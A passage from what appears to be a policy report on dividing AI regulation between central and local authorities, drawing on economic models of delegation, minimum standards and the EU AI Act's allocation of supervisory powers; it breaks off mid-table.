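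So far, the governments have wanted what is best for their residents. Politicians may instead favour an interest group, which gives a different reason for a uniform rule. *Tying Governments' Hands* (Johal and Ulph, 1998) assumes that each government, state or federal, represents either environmentalists, who give damage too much weight, or industrialists, who give it too little. Only the state government in power knows the true damage, so voters can't tell whether a lax rule reflects low damage or a favour to industry.

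Before the elections, voters can therefore either let the winners set policy or fix a rule that is right for the average damage. If the winners set policy, it uses what governments know but also reflects their bias. A fixed rule removes the bias, but nobody can adjust it when the true damage becomes known. Since the two states look the same beforehand, the fixed rule is the same for both. It is uniform because voters distrust their politicians, and it would be uniform even if the federal government could learn every state's damage costs.

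The simple squared-error model gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose the central government knows the best standard for every jurisdiction but shifts all the standards up or down by g, depending on who won the election. This bias has the same effect as local bias did earlier, so a uniform standard fixed in advance is better when g² is larger than Var(θ). If the best standards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, g must again be above 0.29, but if they are spread only from 0.4 to 0.6, a g of 0.06 is enough.

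Johal and Ulph changed their minds about whether federal control makes a fixed rule more attractive. In the early version, which Ulph summarises, voters preferred to limit only the federal government in 48% of the cases examined, only the state governments in 4%, both in 16% and neither in 32%. Voters preferred to limit the federal government more often because, when it has discretion, it has to give something up to get honest reports, whereas a state already knows its own damage.

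The later version in Johal finds the opposite, that voters want to limit the federal government only if they would also want to limit the states. Biased decisions do more harm at state level, where competition between the states is already distorting policy. So if states would be right to keep their discretion, moving the decision to the centre is not by itself a reason for a uniform rule. In both versions it is better to set policy federally than at state level.

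There is some evidence that politicians use their discretion in this way. Sturm and Ulph cite a study by John List and Daniel Sturm of American governors who can't run again because of term limits. Environmental policy changed during those governors' final terms, when they no longer had to please swing voters. That fits the assumption that politicians have leanings of their own, but it doesn't show how strong those leanings are compared with differences in damage.

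The politicians who write a fixed rule may also want to favour producers. In another model that Sturm and Ulph describe, such politicians can agree on a common product standard even though the risk is low, or agree to have none even though the risk is high. Under harmonisation, every jurisdiction then makes the same mistake. If developers had captured the central authority before it wrote an AI standard, fixing that standard in law would protect their influence. The argument for a fixed rule is strongest when voters or legislators can settle the rule before they know which group will hold power.

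### When the centre cannot keep its promises

The designed rules require the federal government to keep a promise that it will later want to break. In the worked example, the government promises limits of 16.5 if both states report low damage. But once it believes the reports, it would do better to set limits of 14.3. If the states expect it to do so, a high-damage state will lie again.

*Communication in Federal Politics* (Kessler, 2010) studies a centre that can't make such promises. Each district can have one public project, and only the district's representative knows how much it is worth there. The representative talks to the central government, or to other delegates in a federal assembly. Nobody can check what representatives say, and there is no direct penalty for saying something false. The centre then does whatever seems best given what it has heard, and the districts share the costs.

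Suppose a project in one district costs 10, split equally among ten districts. Its value to the home district is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, and it is worth nothing to the others. The home district pays only 1, so its representative will recommend any project worth more than 1. The centre knows this, so it learns from a recommendation only that the project is worth between 1 and 20. The average of that range is 10.5, slightly more than the cost, so the centre approves every recommended project, even though nearly half of them are worth less than they cost.

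A small change in the highest possible value can make communication useless. If that value is 18, the average recommended project is worth only 9.5, so the centre rejects them all, including those worth far more than 10. Everyone knows that the districts differ, but the centre treats them alike because it can't learn how. Uniform policy is therefore a result of Kessler's model, whereas Oates assumed it.

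Spillovers can make communication better or worse. Suppose the project also brings other districts benefits of 9, equal to their nine tenths of the cost. It is then worth building nationally whenever its local value is above 1, which is exactly when the representative recommends it. If the outside benefit rises to 9.8, the centre wants to build the project even when the representative advises against it, and so ignores the advice.

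Kessler also finds that more districts make the problem worse when spillovers are small, because each then pays a smaller share of the cost and exaggerates more. She tested two predictions of the model on about 1,400 American municipalities, using the number of councillors as the number of delegates. The predictions are that larger councils spend more per resident, and that they spend relatively less on locally targeted projects such as parks and libraries than on services such as police, fire protection and public transit.

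Kessler found both patterns. An increase from seven councillors to nine was associated with about 6% more spending per resident, or roughly $84 a year. In the basic comparison, a council 10% larger had a ratio of local projects to general services about 5% lower. The difference fell to about 2% when Kessler compared only municipalities in the same state. Spending might also have led to larger councils, so Kessler used council size in 1976 and the local voting system to predict council size in 2001. The results held in most versions of this analysis but were no longer statistically significant once it also accounted for differences between states.

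These tests use data on spending, not on what councillors told one another. The first pattern also follows from older theories in which each district wants projects that others pay for. The change in the mix of spending supports Kessler's theory more directly, but doesn't show that councillors misreported anything.

Money for hospital software would presumably create the same temptation. If fifty states share the cost of replacing the software, A pays a fiftieth and gains by exaggerating how vulnerable its hospitals are. If A had to pay the whole cost, it would have less reason to exaggerate, but it might not replace the software, even though an attack could spread to other states. A's report would be more believable if A had to pay a share of the cost that matched its share of the benefit.

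In AI, each level of regulator also knows something the other doesn't. *Information transmission within federal fiscal architectures* (Dreher, Gehring and colleagues, 2017) models a central and a local government, each with private information. In the model, how well they communicate depends on how far their interests conflict and on which of them decides how much power to decentralise. The best arrangement depends on that conflict and on whose information matters more to the decision.

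Dreher and colleagues compared countries and found that the division of power depended on the relative importance of central and local information. The results differed significantly between federal and unitary countries, as the theory predicted. This is evidence about how countries divide power, but it doesn't establish that a different division would leave them worse off. For AI, it would support central decisions on weapons testing, where the centre knows most, and local decisions on doctors' checks.

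### Whether anyone gathers the information

In all these models, local governments get their information without effort. But A's regulator has to send inspectors to its hospitals, and it may not send them if it dislikes what the centre will do with their findings. Bank supervision is a useful comparison because local and central authorities often examine the same banks.

In the United States, state and federal examiners take turns inspecting banks that have a state charter, at intervals set in advance, and rate each bank's soundness. Because a bank can't choose who comes next, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) could use this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare how the two kinds of examiner treated the same bank.

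Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported worse assets, higher capital ratios and lower returns under federal examiners. Leniency by state examiners was associated with costly outcomes, including more bank failures and lower repayment of government aid.

The researchers linked the difference to how much weight examiners gave the local economy and, to some extent, to the examiners' resources. They found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. Both groups could inspect the same bank, so much of their disagreement probably came from how they judged what they saw. A central authority that relied only on state ratings would have overrated the banks, even if every state examiner had been sincere.

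Greater central power can also reduce how much information local supervisors collect. Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2016), in *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, model a central agency that makes all decisions about banks but relies on local supervisors to inspect them. Local supervisors have less reason to look closely if the agency is tougher than they are, because they expect it to use their findings to act against banks they would have spared.

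The hospital case illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose A's regulator loses 2 points by carrying out an inspection, and the findings go straight to whoever makes the decision. The inspection has a 10% chance of finding a serious fault, in which case A gains 50 points if the tool is withdrawn. It has a 30% chance of finding a minor fault, in which case A would keep the tool and would lose 15 points if it were withdrawn.

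If A makes the decision, the inspection is worth 5 points on average, which is enough to justify doing it. Now suppose the centre decides, and would withdraw the tool for either fault. A still expects to gain 5 points from catching serious faults, but it also expects to lose 4.5 points from withdrawals over minor ones. The inspection is now worth only half a point to A, which is too little to justify it. Because the centre is too strict about minor faults, A's regulator doesn't inspect, and serious faults go unnoticed.

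Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez find that centralisation can make banks safer or riskier, so they do not conclude that supervision should stay local. A tougher central agency applies higher standards, which discourages banks from taking risks, but its poorer information encourages them to take more. The outcome depends on how far the central and local authorities disagree and on how much local effort the central agency needs.

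A central AI authority could reduce the problem by paying for inspections or sending its own inspectors, though both suggestions are inferred from banking. If the centre covered the 2 points in the hospital example, A's regulator would again have a small reason to inspect. Central inspectors would not depend on A's interest, but they would cost more and might understand less of what they saw. The centre could also copy the American rotation, with its inspectors and A's taking turns at the same hospitals, and estimate local bias by comparing their findings over several years.

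## A common minimum that jurisdictions may exceed

A common minimum lets the centre use local knowledge without asking for reports. A's regulator has no reason to lie about A's hospitals, because the minimum does not depend on what the regulator tells the centre.

### Limiting the choices of a better-informed regulator

Economists call this arrangement delegation. A principal has the authority to decide, but an agent with slightly different aims has information the principal lacks. The principal cannot make payments that depend on the agent's choice, so it announces a set of permitted choices and the agent picks the one it likes best. A larger set makes more use of the agent's information but also gives the agent's bias more effect. Here the centre is the principal and the local regulator is the agent. Local choice permits every level, a uniform standard permits only one, and a common minimum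 permits one level and everything above it.

*The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2013) credits Bengt Holmström with first defining and analysing the problem in 1977. He published *On The Theory of Delegation* in 1980. Holmström worked mostly with sets of permitted actions that form a single unbroken range, because such limits are common in practice. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that a single range does better than every other set, including sets with gaps, when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

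Amador and Bagwell give conditions under which a one-sided limit is the best rule. They focus on caps, but the argument also works in reverse for minimums. The regulators' bias must always be towards laxity, and its size must not depend directly on what they privately know. As the standard moves away from its best level, the centre's losses must curve upwards at least half as steeply as the regulator's. High-risk jurisdictions must also be no more common than low-risk ones. A minimum can still be the best rule in some cases that do not meet these conditions.

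In international trade, for example, members of the World Trade Organization agree on the highest tariff each may charge on a product, and many charge less. Amador and Bagwell explain this with a model in which a government faces varying pressure from its own industries, and other governments cannot observe that pressure. The government charges the maximum when the pressure is strong and a lower tariff when it is weak. They cite a simulation in which world trade falls by 9.9% if the major economies raise their tariffs to the agreed maximums, so governments seem to make considerable use of their freedom to charge less.

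### The best minimum

The earlier model of θ and b can show how high the minimum should be, though applying delegation theory to frontier AI in this way is an inference. The best standards θ are again spread evenly from 0 to 1. A local regulator left alone chooses θ − b, but with a minimum f it chooses the larger of θ − b and f.

Jurisdictions with θ below f + b end up at the minimum, where the loss is (f − θ)². The rest still choose θ − b and lose b². As long as f + b is no more than 1, the average loss is

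f³/3 + b³/3 + b²(1 − f − b).

Raising f slightly changes this by f² − b² for each unit of increase. The loss therefore falls until f reaches b and rises after that, so the best minimum is f = b. Substituting b for f gives an average loss of

b² − (4/3)b³.

At this level, the minimum binds every jurisdiction with θ below 2b. Their best standards average b, so the minimum is right for them on average.

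| Local bias b | Local choice | Best uniform standard | Best minimum | Share of jurisdictions at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.009 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 100% |

The three middle columns give average losses. When b is 0.1, a minimum improves little on local choice because there is little bias to correct. At 0.3, where local choice and the uniform standard are almost equally good, the minimum's average loss is about a third lower than that of either. At 0.5, the minimum binds every jurisdiction and becomes a uniform standard.

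The figures for local choice assume that regulators in the safest places can go below 0 on the scale. If 0 means no rule, they can't go below it, which halves the minimum's advantage over local choice. At b = 0.3, the loss under local choice would then be 0.072 instead of 0.090.

A common minimum corrects lax standards in the safest jurisdictions but leaves the full bias in the riskiest. In the hospital example, suppose b is 0.2 and the best standards are still 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Without a minimum, A's regulator chooses 0.6 and B's chooses 0. A minimum of 0.2 corrects B's standard exactly but leaves A's at 0.6, because A already exceeds it. A still gets some of the benefit, since B's best standard reflects harm to people elsewhere, but A's own rule for its fragile hospitals remains as lax as before.

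This is less of a problem when laxity does more harm than excessive strictness. If laxity does r times as much harm, the best minimum rises to b√r, as long as this leaves some jurisdictions above it. If b is 0.1, the best minimum is 0.2 when r is 4 and 0.5 when r is 25. When r is 100, it is 0.91 and binds every jurisdiction. A centre that fears catastrophe this much would choose a uniform standard even if it could set a minimum instead.

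A minimum also suits dangers that depend on the laxest jurisdiction. In the earlier example of fifty regulators who aimed for 0.8 but made random errors, a minimum of 0.8 would remove the weak point near 0.58. About half the regulators would still be stricter than necessary, whereas a uniform standard would prevent both problems.

Under the assumptions used here, letting a jurisdiction go below the minimum after a long application does not improve on a simple minimum. The application might deter regulators without a good reason, but the wasted effort does at least as much harm as the extra flexibility does good. Amador and Bagwell include such wasteful procedures in their theory. Payments between jurisdictions could work better, since Amador and Bagwell also find that governments can improve on a simple tariff cap if they have a sufficiently efficient way to compensate one another.

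### Regulators who are too strict

If regulators are too strict and choose θ + b, the best limit is a ceiling of 1 − b, which is 0.7 when b is 0.3. The average loss is again b² − (4/3)b³. The ceiling stops the jurisdictions with the highest risks from going too far but leaves the others free to set their own standards, so those with the lowest risks stay too strict.

A ceiling can do harm if the centre thinks regulators are too strict when they are too lax. Suppose they are too lax by 0.3 and the centre sets a ceiling of 0.4. A's best standard is 0.8, and it would have chosen 0.5, but the ceiling forces it down to 0.4. Some federal proposals in the United States would work as ceilings on state law, so this mistake could happen in practice.

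But the centre does not always need to know the direction of the bias. Suppose it knows that every regulator is off by 0.3 but not which ones are too lax. It can set a minimum of 0.3 and a ceiling of 0.7. A lax regulator never wants to exceed 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and a strict one never wants to go below 0.3. The minimum therefore constrains only lax regulators and the ceiling only strict ones, and the average loss is 0.054 whatever the mix of the two. The permitted range shrinks as the bias grows, and at b = 0.5 it is a single level.

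### When a few fixed levels do better

If jurisdictions fall into distinct groups, a simple minimum may not be the best rule. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types where allowing only two separate levels does better than any cap.

The same approach works for the two hospital systems. Suppose half of all jurisdictions are like A, with a best standard of 0.8, and half are like B, with a best standard of 0.2. If b is 0.1, their regulators would choose 0.7 and 0.1. If the centre permits only 0.2 and 0.8, A's regulator picks 0.8, which is much closer to 0.7, and B's picks 0.2. Both types of jurisdiction get their best standard, although the centre doesn't know which jurisdictions are fragile. Under the best simple minimum, 0.2, A would stay at 0.7 and the average loss would be 0.005.

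Because of the gap between the levels, A's regulator can't lower its standard slightly. It must either accept the strict level or adopt one that even it considers much too lax. This stops working once b reaches 0.3, because A's regulator would then prefer 0.5, which is equally far from both levels. The centre also has to know where the two groups lie. For frontier AI, the levels might be a basic and an enhanced set of requirements for hospitals, with nothing in between.

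Gaps can also help when local regulators respond too weakly to differences in risk. Removing the middle levels pushes them towards more distinct choices, according to the review of earlier work in *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026).

### How other jurisdictions respond

So far, each regulator has chosen without considering what the others do. In Ulph's model of two exporting states, a minimum imposed on one state changes what the other wants, and the direction of the change depends on how the states regulate.

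Suppose each state limits its firm's emissions, and a common minimum forces the low-damage state to tighten its limit. Its firm produces less, so the other state's firm sells more. If that state keeps its limit, its firm has to clean up all the extra pollution, and each further unit costs more to remove. The damage has not changed, so the state gains by relaxing its limit a little.

If the states tax emissions instead, the other state's firm again sells more, but it cleans up the same amount as before because the tax per unit is the same. All the extra pollution escapes and each further unit does more damage, so the other state gains by raising its tax. Sturm and Ulph explain that this is the "ratchet" supporters of minimum standards hope for, and that emission limits do not produce it.

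The invented example from the previous section illustrates how large these effects might be. The damage costs are again 0.5 and 1.5, but each state now knows the other's cost. The payoffs under a tax include the revenue, which the state keeps.

| Rule | Low-damage state sets | High-damage state sets | Payoff, low-damage state | Payoff, high-damage state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emission limits, states choose | 24.5 | 11.9 | 1,154 | 868 |
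| No limit may exceed 23 | 23.0 | 12.0 | 1,152 | 883 |
| Emission taxes, states choose | 6.7 | 13.7 | 1,141 | 845 |
| No tax may be below 8 | 8.0 | 13.9 | 1,142 | 866 |

Under a minimum on emission limits, the high-damage state relaxes its own limit slightly, raising its emissions by only about a fifteenth of the cut that the minimum forces on its neighbour, and the low-damage state ends up worse off. Both states gain under a modest minimum on taxes, because the high-damage state responds by raising its own tax slightly. Either state has a veto in Ulph's model, so the minimum on limits fails and the one on taxes can pass. But the two states together gain in both cases, so a centre that can overrule one state, as a federal legislature often can, could adopt either minimum.

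Other assumptions can reverse the result for emission limits. Kanbur, Keen and van Wijnbergen (1995) modelled the North American free trade area with capital that could move between countries. According to Ulph, when one country in their model tightened its limits, the other did too, so a minimum could benefit both. Ulph also reports that identical standards were unacceptable if the countries differed enough. Sturm and Ulph later cited the same work to show that a minimum may fail to raise standards elsewhere. Ulph's account is more detailed because it includes the assumption behind the result.

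Whether AI rules resemble emission limits or taxes depends on what a company must do when it gains customers, though this comparison is an inference. Suppose a minimum standard raises costs for a hospital software company in B, and a competitor in A wins some of its business. If A requires a fixed set of tests before a product goes on sale, the tests cost the same as before but now protect more patients, so A's regulator has a reason to require more tests, as with taxes. If A instead caps the total risk from a product, the company must add safeguards as it gains customers. Each further safeguard costs more, so A has a reason to relax the cap, as with emission limits.

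Most duties in current frontier AI laws prescribe tasks, such as testing models and securing their weights, so they seem closer to the tax case. A rule requiring a safety case to show that the yearly probability of disaster is below some figure is more like an emission limit. The evidence for either comparison is thin because Ulph derived these reactions from a model of pollution.

Hitzig and Niswonger (2022), in *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts*, cite the argument that governments often restrict an activity rather than tax it because a breach of a limit is cheaper to spot than a missed payment. Their own model, which treats the regulation of contracts as delegation, suggests that restricting the permitted choices works mainly against harm to outsiders, and that governments need other tools to share costs and benefits fairly. If the same applies between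 jurisdictions, a minimum could protect A from a lax rule in B but would not settle who should pay for that protection.

### Errors in setting and using a minimum

The centre can set the minimum somewhat too low or too high and still do better than with the best uniform standard. With b at 0.3, the loss is 0.054 at the best minimum of 0.3, 0.063 at a minimum of 0.1, and 0.069 at a minimum of 0.5. But nobody may notice when a minimum is too low, because most regulators exceed it and compliance looks good. Bargaining also tends to lower the minimum if every jurisdiction has to agree to it. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, find a similar effect when a regulator caps a monopoly's price without knowing its costs. The best cap is higher, and so less demanding, if the firm can close down instead of operating at a loss.

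A more serious danger is that regulators treat the minimum as sufficient. A's regulator might copy the central rule because it is easier to defend in court or because companies insist that compliance proves safety. If every regulator did so at b = 0.3, the minimum would become a uniform standard, and the average loss would be 0.123, higher than under either local choice or the best uniform standard.

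In the model, the minimum loses its advantage if too many regulators who would have gone further stop there instead. With b at 0.3, a uniform standard does better once about 42% of them stop. With b at 0.1, the minimum offers so small an improvement that local choice does better if even 1% stop. So where local bias is small, the centre should be reluctant to set a minimum that might discourage local effort. Experience with tariffs suggests that governments don't always move to a shared limit, but writing a good safety rule takes more expertise than charging a lower tariff.

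Companies can react in the same way. A developer that would have tested its AI system more thoroughly may stop at the legal minimum, especially if its competitors do. The simple model leaves this out because, in it, the standard in force fully determines how safe the product is.

Companies also face compliance costs when jurisdictions add to the minimum. Suppose each jurisdiction that exceeds the minimum adds a cost of k = 0.05, in the same units as the other losses. With b at 0.3, 40% of jurisdictions exceed it, so the total loss rises from 0.054 to 0.074. This is below the 0.083 under the uniform standard and the 0.140 under local choice. The uniform standard does better only when k is above about 0.073. If k is substantial, the centre should set the minimum somewhat higher, because fewer jurisdictions would then add their own rules and companies would need fewer separate versions.

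### When the centre does not know how risk is spread

The best minimum depends on how local risks are distributed, which the centre may not know for a new technology. He et al. examine a principal (here, the centre) who knows only the range in which the best choices could fall and the size of the bias of the agent (the local regulator). The principal judges each rule by the largest loss it could cause.

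On this test, if b is no more than 0.5, no fixed set of permitted levels can do better than local choice, which guarantees a loss of at most b². This is because any rule that lets regulators respond to local conditions leaves some jurisdiction where the regulator can act on its full bias. If b is above 0.5, the best fixed rule is a single level of 0.5, for which the largest loss is 0.25.

The minimum derived earlier, f = b, is consistent with this result. The safest possible jurisdiction has a best standard of 0 but must meet b, so it loses b², and no jurisdiction loses more. The maximum loss is therefore the same as under local choice, and the average loss is lower if risks are evenly spread. A higher minimum would raise the maximum loss. If b is 0.3, a minimum of 0.4 could cause a loss of 0.16 in the safest jurisdiction, compared with 0.09 under a minimum of 0.3.

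The centre can improve the guarantee by choosing the rule at random. He and colleagues give an example where the bias, b, is 0.5, adapted here to regulators who are too lax. With probability one third, the centre imposes a standard of 0.75 everywhere. Otherwise, it lets regulators choose any level from 0 upwards. The fixed standard works badly in safe places and the free choice works badly in risky ones, so combining them reduces the largest expected loss from 0.25 to about 0.19. The advantage shrinks quickly as the bias falls. By their formula, the best random rule reduces the largest expected loss from 0.090 to 0.081 when b is 0.3, and makes almost no difference when b is 0.1.

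Jia considers a principal who also knows the average of the agent's preferred choices, as a centre might after a rough national survey. The best rule is then to set a limit at random and announce it before the agent chooses, which gives a better guarantee than any fixed limit. When the average is 0.5 and b is 0.25, the expected loss is at most 0.054, compared with 0.063 if the agent chooses freely. Jia's agent is biased upwards and faces a random cap, so lax regulators, who are biased downwards, would face a random minimum.

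Governments rarely set legal limits by lottery, as Jia acknowledges, and a legislature would struggle to defend a hospital safety rule chosen this way. Part of the random rule that He and colleagues recommend is more familiar. For lax regulators, it would make a strict default available to everyone, rule out the levels just below it, and sometimes permit a range of much looser ones. A jurisdiction could then leave the default only by adopting a substantially weaker standard, which would appeal mainly to places with little risk. But without the lottery, this arrangement can't guarantee a smaller loss than local choice.

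## Central rules for models and local rules for their use

The centre and local regulators can regulate different things instead of sharing control over one standard. The centre regulates the model, whose weights are the same wherever people run it, and local regulators govern its use, which they can observe more easily. For example, the centre would oversee the security of the weights and tests of whether the model can help people build weapons, while A's regulator would decide whether a doctor must check every dose the model suggests.

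The squared-error model illustrates the possible gain, though applying it to two stages is an inference. Suppose the best rule for AI models varies little between jurisdictions, from 0.7 to 0.9, but local bias is 0.3 because most victims of a lax rule live elsewhere. Suppose also that the best rule for use varies from 0 to 1 and local bias is 0.1.

| Who sets the rules | Loss at the model stage | Loss at the use stage | Total |
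|---|---|---|---|
| Local regulators set both | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| The centre sets one level for each stage | 0.003 | 0.083 | 0.087 |
| The centre regulates the model, local regulators its use | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.013 |

Setting central rules for models and local rules for their use cuts the loss by about 85% compared with uniform central rules for both stages. But this estimate depends on the assumptions that harm from careless use mostly stays local and that a rule on use doesn't affect how carefully developers build the model.

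*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models in the United States, argues that one regulator could handle the model stage because few companies can afford to train such models and they follow a standard process. The regulator would authorise each large training run in advance and agree with the developer on experiments to show that the model is safe. If the results were good enough, the regulator would issue a card stating the conditions for legal deployment. The proposal is based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types.

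Even a small jurisdiction has some advantages in enforcing rules on use. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, point out that a government can punish a company on its own territory without help from abroad. They expect many small and medium-sized companies to build applications on frontier models, so no single company would have the power to resist enforcement. They also expect that companies that obey the rules would want the government to catch competitors that don't. But they add that deployers can't deal with every risk from a general-purpose model, and that few governments can enforce their rules against large foreign developers.

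### What each side must tell the other

To write sensible rules for hospitals, A's regulator needs to know which languages the developer tested, which faults the developer found and under what conditions it considers the model safe. The regulator also needs to hear about updates, since a new version may behave differently from the one its hospitals tried. The deployment card in *Certified Safe* could include much of this information.

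The centre, in turn, needs reports on how the model performs in use. If a tool confuses two drug names, A's regulator can suspend it in A but can't tell whether the fault lies in the local software or the model. If the model is at fault, the same mistake may be going unnoticed in B's hospitals. Only the developer or an authority that receives reports from many places is likely to see the pattern.

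A local regulator has less reason to lie in these exchanges than in the reports in Ulph's model, because its own rules don't depend on what it tells the centre. It may still keep quiet about faults if it fears the centre will withdraw a tool its hospitals like.

### How the European Union divides authority

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, comes closest to this arrangement. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission (2025). Article 53 requires providers of these models to keep technical documentation and to tell companies that build on the models what they can and can't do, with some exemptions for open-source models.

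Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties. Systemic risk is risk that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely through the products built on them. Under Article 51, every model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is presumed to pose this risk. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, including by attacking them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

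The code of practice, whose safety chapter CSIS compared with the American bills, explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. Until formal European standards exist, providers can use the code to show that they comply. Those who don't sign must show compliance another way.

Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the rules for models, which it does through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents (Article 91), test a model (Article 92) and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model (Article 93). Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fine for model providers as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Act applies whichever is higher.

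National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale in each member state, supervise most AI systems built on these models. But in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, refined and widened the AI Office's role. Under the new Article 75, the Office alone supervises a system if the system's developer, or another company in its group, also built the underlying model. The Office also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions to these rules leave several sensitive fields to national authorities.

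| What someone has to supervise | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| A general assistant built by the model's own developer | The AI Office |
| Hospital software that another company built on the model | A national authority |
| A medical device, even if the model's developer built it | A national authority |
| A safety system for critical infrastructure, even if the model's developer built it | A national authority |
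| A hospital's use of any of these | A national authority |

Because of the medical exception, supervision in the wrong-dose case depends on which product doctors use. If a developer sells a dosing tool as a medical device, the national authority supervises it. If doctors instead ask the developer's general assistant about doses, the AI Office supervises the developer and the national authority supervises the hospital.

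National authorities have more power to enforce rules on use than to write them. The AI Act sets common requirements for AI systems, and according to its first recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of these systems unless the Act allows it. A could probably still require a second doctor to check each dose, because the EU treaties leave the running of health services to member states. But A couldn't simply impose a stricter safety standard on hospital software. The EU therefore uses local knowledge mainly to find breaches of a common rule. This captures less of the gain in the table above than local rules on use would.

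### How information moves between the levels

Independent experts, companies and national authorities can all bring information about models to the Commission. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or should count as a model with systemic risk. The Commission can then use its powers to investigate. Article 89 lets companies that build on a model complain about its provider, and Article 88 lets national authorities ask the Commission to use its powers.

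National authorities can also get information from the Commission's AI Office. Article 75 lets an authority ask the Office for facts about the underlying model if it can't get them itself and needs them to finish investigating a high-risk system, meaning one in a field where the Act imposes strict requirements. The Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. This would help A's regulator find out whether the developer already knew that its model confused two drug names.

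When the AI Office has sole charge of a system, a national authority that suspects an infringement must instead send the Office a reasoned request describing the facts and the rule it thinks the company broke. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. It must take "utmost account" of the request but can decline to act if it gives reasons. A fault could continue to injure patients during that time, although the national authority can still act against a hospital that breaks the rules on use.

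The Omnibus also changed who receives some incident reports. Normally, Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authority of the member state where it happened. If the AI Office supervises the system, the provider reports to the Office instead, and the Office promptly passes the information to the member state where the provider or its legal representative is located.

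Suppose a developer with its representative in B sells a system that ranks emergency calls, and the system sends an ambulance too late in A. The developer reports the incident to the AI Office, which must inform B's authority. The provision doesn't mention A's authority, which knows most about A's ambulance service. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring the ambulance service, as the system's user, to notify the authorities too. But the service can only do this if it recognises that software caused the delay.

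The AI Office can use local knowledge in its own investigations. It may ask national authorities to inspect companies on its behalf. With their agreement, it may also appoint their staff as experts. It must share what it learns from this monitoring with the relevant authorities, and it must notify a country's authority before restricting a system on that country's market. These provisions reduce the Office's dependence on voluntary reports, but they don't ensure that anyone has already studied local conditions.

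Staffing could limit all of this. In 2024, Hacker and colleagues compared the €46.5 million planned for the AI Office with €116 million for the British testing institute. The Omnibus now requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources but sets no amount. The Office can also recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules.

### When a compliant system still presents a risk

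A high-risk system can meet every requirement and still be dangerous in A's hospitals. According to the European Commission's public summary, *Article 82*, a national authority that finds such a risk must require the company to correct it by a deadline. The member state informs the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission decides whether the measure was justified.

Before the authority can act, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 82* requires it to evaluate the system under Article 79, the general procedure for risky systems, and to consult the national body that protects fundamental rights.

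This is the Act's clearest opportunity to use local knowledge, but it suits purely local risks badly. According to the Commission's summary, the provider must correct all the systems on the market, which in the Act means the whole EU market. If the danger comes from A's old hospital software, a correction designed for A could burden hospitals in B that never had the problem. A measure that applied only to hospitals with old software would avoid this, if the Commission accepted it.

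Another gap arises when the AI Office has sole charge of the system. The new procedure for national requests covers suspected infringements, so it doesn't clearly cover a system that complies with the rules but is dangerous in A. The Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, so it could presumably use Article 82 itself, but it would need to learn of the danger and take A's account seriously.

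For now, Article 82 has little practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems. The Omnibus postponed the rules that define and govern these systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as emergency calls and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. A recital quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu extends the procedure for risky systems to prohibited systems and to those that break transparency rules, but a dosing tool would not normally belong to either group. Until August 2028, A's regulator would have to rely mainly on medical device law.

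The EU has already begun enforcing its rules for model developers, while much of its oversight of local risks depends on high-risk rules that do not yet apply. According to Digital Policy Alert, the AI Office's new powers over systems took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the Commission's power to fine model providers. Article 91 allows formal requests for information like those the Office sent in August, and a company that ignores one or gives false answers risks a fine.

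### How a weak rule on use can make a product less safe

Regulating only how AI is used could go wrong, though governments might prefer it because local companies are easier to reach than foreign developers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how, using a model in which a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company adapts it for one field, such as health care. Both can invest in the product's performance and safety.

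The game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, for the specialist's finished product, or for both.
2. The developer chooses how much to invest in performance and safety, knowing how the specialist will respond.
3. The specialist adds its own investment and sells the product.
4. The two companies divide the revenue in shares fixed before they invested.

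Either company can also refuse to take part, in which case neither earns anything.

In the main example, each unit of safety or performance brings in one unit of revenue, which the two companies split equally. An investment of x costs x², so each extra improvement costs more than the last. Without regulation, each company invests until a small further improvement would cost more than its half of the resulting revenue. Each company therefore invests 0.25 in safety, which gives the finished product a total safety level of 0.50.

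Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.40, a level it already exceeds. The developer can now invest nothing in safety, and the specialist will still have to reach 0.40. The developer would lose 0.05 in revenue but save 0.0625 in costs, so it stops investing, and the product becomes less safe than it was without a rule.

The table applies the paper's formulas to this rule and some others in the same example. Profits include the revenue and cost of performance, which stay the same throughout.

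| Rule | Developer's safety investment | Specialist's safety investment | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
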